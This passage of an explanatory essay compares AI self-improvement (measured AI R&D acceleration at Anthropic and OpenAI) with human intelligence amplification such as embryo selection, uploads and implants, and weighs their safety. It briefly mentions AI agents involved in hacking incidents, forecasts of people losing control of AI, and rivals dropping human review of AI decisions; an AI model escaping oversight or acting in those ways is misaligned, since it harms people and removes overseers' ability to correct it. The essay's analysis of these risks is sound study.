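Good's explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and AI companies have begun to measure how close theirs are. One early step is reproducing published research. In a test called CORE-Bench, an AI system receives a paper's code and data and has to rerun everything to confirm the findings. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

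In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic rated the work using its own Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures. The index also measures how people and AI share the work, not how fast it goes.

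OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

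People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

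OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies the agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive. If output grows only with the square root of team size, the figure falls to 1.29. Either would be a substantial gain, but both estimates rest on answers to a hypothetical question.

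*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an independent test with a less impressive result. Agents were asked to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain. This is a demanding standard, because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked, and a single technique is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that agents are much better at carrying out research than at finding the idea that makes it worthwhile.

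### Is progress speeding up?

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Given the earlier figures, this finding contradicts the public statement less than it seems to.

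METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead. Its data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, so the unreleased models matter a great deal to the result.

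Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

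OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic both track their models with versions of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI reports that its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the leading models of all companies since late 2024. The two periods overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests an acceleration of perhaps 17%, far less than a doubling. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. Either Anthropic uses AI much more effectively, or METR's estimate is too high, or the two sets of scores are not comparable.

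Even a real doubling would be only one turn of the cycle. The data cover about a year, which is too short to distinguish a growing acceleration from a single increase in speed. Gaining twice as many index points a year means twice as much progress only if each point is equally valuable, which is the problem Chalmers raised about measuring intelligence.

Much of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from people who use AI as a research assistant. Vinge's definition of IA is broad enough to include them, so the strongest sign of a feedback loop so far comes from amplified humans. But each cycle improves the AI without changing the researchers' brains. If AI learns to supply the ideas as well, the loop could continue without the researchers.

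### Selecting and editing genes

Biological enhancement, which Vinge also listed, is a useful comparison because researchers can estimate its gains fairly well and each cycle takes a very long time.

In *embryo selection*, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA and implants the one with the best predicted result. To predict intelligence, it adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo, in IQ points, is about

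E(n) × 15 × √(v/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variance in IQ that the DNA score predicts. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population. E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos exceeds the average. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of 4.2 IQ points from choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. These figures correspond to a DNA score that explains half of the differences in IQ (v = 0.5), far better than any real score. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that the scores then available would yield about 2.5 points. Newer scores explain about 12%, and by the formula, choosing the best of ten embryos would yield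 5.7 points. The true gain is probably smaller, because DNA scores predict differences between siblings less well than those between families. Many patients also have fewer than ten usable embryos.

A gain of 5.7 IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one child. But if a whole generation gained that much, more than three times as many people would score above 145, which could matter for research.

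*Iterated embryo selection* might achieve far more. Laboratories would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again, all before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from ten rounds of one-in-ten selection at up to 130 IQ points. No one has scored that high, so nobody knows whether the small genetic effects would still add up. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made in the laboratory. A major obstacle in people is that a cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, as well as the right DNA, to develop into a healthy baby.

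Editing embryos directly would avoid the rounds of selection, but it would require many precise changes to a single cell without causing damage elsewhere. Editing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and many of the relevant genes act mainly while the brain is developing.

A child selected as an embryo today would be ready to do research in the late 2040s at the earliest. Even if iterated selection made each generation ten times as fast at research as the one before, a thousandfold gain would take three generations, or about sixty years.

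### Cycle times compared

The table compares the routes with AI by the time from one generation of improvement to the next, but some generations bring larger improvements than others. A new AI model might be a small step, while iterated embryo selection might produce a very large one.

| Route | State in late 2026 | Time between generations | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Finishes nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | One to two months between Anthropic's latest internal models | Chips, experiments and human ideas |
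| People with AI tools | In daily use, with measured gains from below zero to about twofold | The same, plus up to nine months of learning | Review and other human work |
| Brain implants | Paralysed people control computers, but no healthy person has become more intelligent | Years for hardware, weeks for software | Surgery, trials and the speed of thought |
| Networks of people | Billions of people online | Years | How fast people adopt new tools, and how many people there are |
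| Uploads | None of any mammal | Unknown, perhaps a year per tested change | Brain mapping now, chips and trials later |
| Biological enhancement | Embryo selection with small expected gains | Twenty years or more | Childhood |

The gap of one to two months between AI models makes development look faster than it is, because companies work on several models at once and each takes longer than that to develop. But even if each generation took a year, AI would go through twenty generations while one enhanced child grew up.

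AI tools are the only amplifier that can keep up with AI, because each new AI model can make its users more capable within weeks. It may also take over some of their work, so this route depends most on whether people continue to add anything. Uploads might eventually have a short cycle too. The one-year figure assumes a trial that lasts five years for the subject, run at five times human speed, and the trial can't begin until there is an upload to test.

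### Dates for uploads and for AI

Forecasts for human uploads range over most of a century. In 2014 Sandberg built a model that repeatedly drew plausible values for inputs such as the growth of computing power, the level of detail an emulation needs and the speed of neuroscience, and recorded when every requirement would be met. Assuming uploading ever arrives, the model put the chance of it arriving by 2040 at 10%, by 2059 at 50% and by 2074 at 75%. The model makes its assumptions explicit, but its results can be no better than the guesses behind them, and nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

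Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Their median predictions for a whole brain emulation were 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Neuroscientists know the difficulties, but they have no special skill at predicting technology a century ahead. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were far more optimistic and at one point gave brain emulation a 48% chance by 2039. Prices for such distant dates are weak evidence, because traders can make quicker profits elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct a mistake.

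AI forecasts vary widely too. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it benefits if investors believe in that target. Zvi calculates that a naive extrapolation from METR's report would put AI that develops its own successors less than a year away, but the trend is based on about a year of data from one company. Experts have also underestimated AI's effect. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

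In late 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For when every occupation could be fully automated, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap shows that at least some of the answers were given with little thought. The survey also predates the agents that now do research tasks.

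The present state of each technology is better evidence than these forecasts of which will come first. AI already does part of the work of improving AI, while nobody has yet emulated everything a worm does. The forecasts still allow someone optimistic about uploads and pessimistic about AI to expect uploads first. But they are not independent, because someone who expects uploads by 2039 may be assuming that powerful AI will arrive earlier and solve the remaining problems.

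### What could change the order

AI progress might stall as growth curves flatten or energy and chips run short. According to The Decoder, this is one of three futures Anthropic considered, but Anthropic thought it unlikely because it had seen no flattening so far. Vinge described a similar possibility in 1993. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off and the intellectual runaway would never come.

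A stall in AI would help some human routes more than others. Uploads need far more chips than present AI to do the same work, and brain mapping relies on AI to trace nearly all the neurons, so a shortage of chips or a halt in AI's progress would delay uploads too. Embryo selection depends much less on either and would gain the most from a long stall, but the stall would have to last at least twenty years for it to produce a single generation of enhanced researchers.

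Governments or companies might also slow AI deliberately. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Vinge doubted that such restraint could last, because every advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. For uploads to arrive first on Sandberg's median date, a slowdown would have to last more than thirty years, so a pause of a year or two would make almost no difference to the order.

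AI might also arrive first and then make the human routes possible. Capable AI could trace neurons, infer how they behave from what they look like, and design better microscopes and electrodes. This could bring uploads decades earlier than Sandberg's model predicts, but they would then be a product of superhuman AI, so they could not cause the singularity that Vinge had in mind. Physical work, such as building enough microscopes to image a whole brain, would also take time. AI might also design much better ways to edit embryos, but the children would still take about twenty years to grow up.

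## Is amplifying humans safer than building AI?

Few people still expect intelligence amplification to be the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, but some support it as the safer way. They fear that companies will build AI far more capable than people before anyone solves the *alignment* problem, which is how to make AI act as people would want. Yudkowsky, among others, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if nobody has solved it. An amplified person, by contrast, would start out with human values.

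Some supporters of intelligence amplification want amplified people to solve alignment before anyone builds superhuman AI. Others want people to merge with machines, so that superhuman minds would be partly human.

### Smarter people to solve alignment

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. A halt would only delay such AI, and his plan, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (known online as tsvibt) describes it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is for much smarter people to solve alignment in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification and gives several further reasons to think it would make extinction less likely.

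His main reason is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to build a powerful AI than one that also benefits people. Developers who only want power can learn from repeated failures, but those who want safety may get only one attempt at superhuman AI, so they have to understand the problem in advance. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps destruction.

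Benson-Tilsen also applies the *reversal test*, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised for judging enhancements. Making everyone less intelligent probably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. He gives a good reply in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects the arguments against his own position. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change in either direction could weaken them. That adaptation, rather than coincidence, might make today's level the safest for now.

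He also hopes that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger more clearly, since most of them don't want to die, though he admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He adds that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. This seems optimistic, because a company could copy a capable AI as often as it liked, but not a genius.

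### Merging to avoid being left behind

Musk has a different aim for Neuralink. When the company first presented its technology in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that implants would give them the option of merging with it, which he calls symbiosis.

Altman made a similar case in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative was for humanity to act as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

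Altman defined a merge very loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought that phones and social media had already begun the process. His argument requires a much stronger merge, because people and AI would stop competing only if they shared the same aims. Neither a friendship nor a fast connection gives an AI its user's aims.

Altman also thought the process probably could not be stopped. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that advocates tend to describe going beyond human limits as both a contest for survival and fate. If a merge will happen anyway, it isn't much of a strategy, though he thought people could still influence its form. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that humanity would disappear even in his good outcome. Altman now describes his goal more modestly. According to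 The Nation (2026), he wrote in May that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more careful argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He expected somebody to build superhuman AI eventually unless a world government could watch every small group with a few processors. He thought people using tools by hand could not compete with such an AI, so he proposed brain-computer interfaces first and perhaps uploads later. If people gave feedback at every step of a decision, they would have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would have fewer chances to do something they hated. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise starts from the view that strict limits on AI would need unprecedented surveillance, and concludes that people need to merge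 with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world.

The obvious difficulty is that amplifying humans may take too long. *We have to Upgrade* (2023), which supports merging with AI, guesses that people will lose control of AI in about six years and that a serious upgrade to the human mind will take about fifteen. On those figures, the upgrade would arrive around 2038, nine years after people lost control in about 2029.

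A reply beneath the essay argued that even an upgrade that came in time would let people keep up for only a few weeks or months. The AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so nearly all of the combined mind's ability would soon come from the AI. The reply added that people shouldn't let an AI write to their brains unless they trust it, and that an AI they trust could understand them well enough through speech. If so, amplification can help only by improving the decisions people make early on, such as how to build the first powerful AI. Implants might have one narrower use, letting the leaders of rival countries prove they are telling the truth about an AI treaty.

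### When the person is the slow part

Buterin's safeguard works only if the person really understands what they are approving. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expressed the problem as a simple formula. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. The amount of processing a person can put into genuine consent is then

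g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

where g rises with both quantities. The limit exists because the brain has to process everything that flows through it, so F can't exceed Φ. A more powerful machine changes neither side of the limit.

This follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that whatever makes consent valid has to happen in the brain, so it is not evidence about real implants. People can consent to surgery they don't fully understand because they trust the surgeon, but alignment research is still trying to determine whether to trust the AI. Kitamura suggests adding laboratory-grown brain tissue to raise the limit, at a growing risk to the person's identity.

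Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI takes one minute to prepare a decision and a merged person needs nine more to understand and approve it. A rival who leaves out the person can make ten decisions in the same time. Something similar was already happening at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI increased the number of changes.

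Buterin favours merging partly because he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on superhuman AI. A law that protected merged people from faster machines, for example by requiring a person to approve important decisions, would be about as hard to enforce, since the same small groups would have to obey it.

### Would smarter people speed up dangerous AI?

Some amplified people would probably work on building AI. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace and a solution to alignment is twenty years away. If amplification doubled the speed of both, they would take five and ten years, and the solution would still come too late. In general, if alignment needs A years and AI needs C, and amplification makes them a and c times as fast, the solution comes first only if

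a / c > A / C

To help in this example, amplification would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as it speeds up AI research. If AI development were halted, any speedup in alignment research would help, which is why Yudkowsky's plan depends so heavily on the halt.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why the ratio might be unfavourable. AI researchers can run many experiments, see quickly what works and combine new ideas. Alignment researchers have no superhuman AI to test, and much of their progress is learning why a plan would fail. Their work may also depend more on patience and humility, which a technology aimed at IQ might not improve. Governments would gain even less, because negotiating a treaty or persuading voters requires time more than new ideas.

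Amplified researchers could also defeat a halt that would work against today's companies. Inspectors can find the huge data centres that companies use to train the largest models. Theoretical research on better methods needs only ordinary computers, so it is much harder to detect, and Benson-Tilsen expects it to gain the most from greater intelligence because it lacks new ideas.

Benson-Tilsen replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem that more intelligence could help solve. But he could give the same reply to almost any objection, and it doesn't show that people would solve this problem before the extra researchers did harm.

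A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence makes people better at choosing what to work on. By rough estimates, millions of people have an IQ above 145, but hardly any of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is a fair warning, though hardly anyone with an average IQ is trying either. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of each group that works on the problem.

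Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment would benefit most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from many who are only somewhat smarter. That would favour a technology that makes a small number of people far more intelligent, which is close to what worried Vinge.

### Who would get it first?

Vinge had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that this was a danger, because millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this hostility is unnecessary today, when losers can copy the winners' methods or join them. Still, he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

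Amplifying humans might be safer, because a mind built from scratch won't necessarily be kind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argues that possible minds could have a far wider range of values than animals do, and that most of the large changes such minds might make to the world would kill people. Human values at least include a wish for some people to survive.

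Benson-Tilsen thinks amplification's effect on power depends on how many people have access to it. If only a few people have a technology, they can use it to escape everyone else's rules, but if most people have it, the majority also becomes better at restraining the few who would do harm. He therefore argues for general access, and doubts that restricting amplification to people of good character would be practical or ethical.

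General access could still come late. Suppose everyone else gets each improvement five years after the elite, and each improvement makes people 1.5 times as capable. If a new one arrives every five years, the elite is always 1.5 times as capable as everyone else. If a new one arrives every year, the elite is five improvements ahead, or about 7.6 times as capable. So a delay that is tolerable when amplification is slow becomes dangerous when it is fast.

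Members of the elite might also be well-meaning but wrong. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of amplified people could form a close community, make the same mistakes and become too confident to listen to anyone else. The rest of society might also trust them too much.

### Would changed minds keep human values?

People with amplified intelligence would start with human values but may not keep them. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares people who become more capable but no wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Developers would probably aim to raise IQ because they can measure it, while nobody has an equally good test of wisdom.

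The people who chose amplification might also already differ from others. If most people considered it reckless, the first users would tend to be those who ignore warnings, and they might ignore warnings about AI too.

These worries are more serious for larger changes. Benson-Tilsen has in mind a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, which would make an average person about as clever as some people already are. Those people's values vary widely but are recognisably human. Uploads with extra neurons have no such precedent, and Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

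Growth alone might change someone. Vinge thought that a mind living for thousands of years would have to keep growing or become like a repeating tape. He wondered what fellow feeling a mind that had grown enough could have for the person it used to be.

Competition could have a similar effect without anyone choosing it, as with Shulman's self-sacrificing copies. Returning uploads to a saved state would prevent drift, but the operators would then decide which values to keep.

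### Uploads first, or brain-like AI by accident?

An unedited upload would avoid many of these problems. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, claims that superhuman minds modelled closely on the human brain would avoid the alignment problem entirely, if they arrived before other superhuman AI. The post counts rough imitations of the brain among these minds, which is a mistake if human values depend on details that such imitations leave out.

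That is close to Bostrom's main worry about emulation research. He expects it to lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. An emulation works only if researchers get nearly everything right, but an AI company can benefit from copying a single useful part. Suppose neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns so much from so few examples. An upload might still be decades away, but a company could immediately build that method into its next model, giving it a human ability without the rest of the human mind.

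Machine learning could further blur the line between uploading a person and building an AI. If researchers trained a network to fill in whatever they couldn't measure in the brain, the result might behave like the original person for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. But AI companies have made a lot of progress without copying the brain, so brain research may have less to add to AI than it seemed to in 2014. Mapping the brain's wiring also seems less risky than working out how it learns, because a map alone doesn't reveal the learning method.

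*Superintelligence 27*, from the same online reading group as the earlier guides to Bostrom's book, summarises three possible safety benefits of uploads and his doubts about each:

- People understand human minds better than AI. But they would understand altered uploads much less well, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Uploads would have human values. But an upload might be accurate enough to do a job without being accurate enough to keep its values, and humans are often not very nice.
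- The transition might be slower, which would give people more time to respond. But it might not be, and a slow transition would make it more likely that several rival powers emerged.

Uploads could also go on to build superhuman AI, which would be a second transition. Bostrom thought this one might be less abrupt, since fast and numerous uploads would already be in charge. But people would have to survive both transitions. He concluded that uploads would probably make the first one safer, but that it was unclear whether they would reduce the total risk.

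Salamon, reporting joint work with Shulman, was more hopeful. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If an uploading project had the same lead and its uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have four thousand years of their own time to make AI safe. At about five times human speed, the estimated limit for today's chips, they would have only twenty years, which would still be valuable but much less decisive.

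She also pointed out that uploads would speed up along with computers. An AI that seemed to ordinary people to get faster every year would not seem to get faster to the uploads, which would make it easier to supervise.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They thought earlier uploads would be safer, as Sandberg did in his argument about hardware overhang. They also tentatively preferred scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because the first uploads would then be copies of more people. Computer security mattered too. Uploads could upset the balance of power between countries if thieves could easily take over other people's processors, but if owners could protect their machines, open research would be safer than secret research.

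Supporters of emulation therefore want to speed it up without speeding up brain-like AI, but Salamon noted that both benefit from better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Eth suggested developing nanoscale probes that record from inside the brain, which would help emulation more than brain-like AI because emulation depends more on fine detail.

### How much time each plan needs

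Merging with AI would have to be fast, because merged people could stay in control only if they kept up with AI every year for as long as it improved. Slowly amplifying alignment researchers could be enough if AI development were halted for long enough, since they would have to solve alignment only once.

The halt would have to be very long. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* was that $200 million to $1 billion could make large genetic gains technically possible within five to ten years. The children would then need another twenty years to grow up, so the first of them would start work after 25 to 30 years. Another commenter guessed about fifty years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying anything stronger.

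*New cause area* (2026), a post that recommends funding this research, accepts that a pause comes first but argues that people would eventually need a way out of it. The post estimates that having that way out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, even if AI will probably arrive much sooner. The estimate would be correct if, for example, dangerous AI had a 5% chance of first arriving in that decade and amplified people had a 20% chance of making it safe. Nobody can measure either number, but a small chance of preventing extinction could still justify the cost.

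A slow transition would still carry some of the dangers. Values could change over several generations without anyone noticing, and research on emulation could lead to brain-like AI even if nobody completed an upload.
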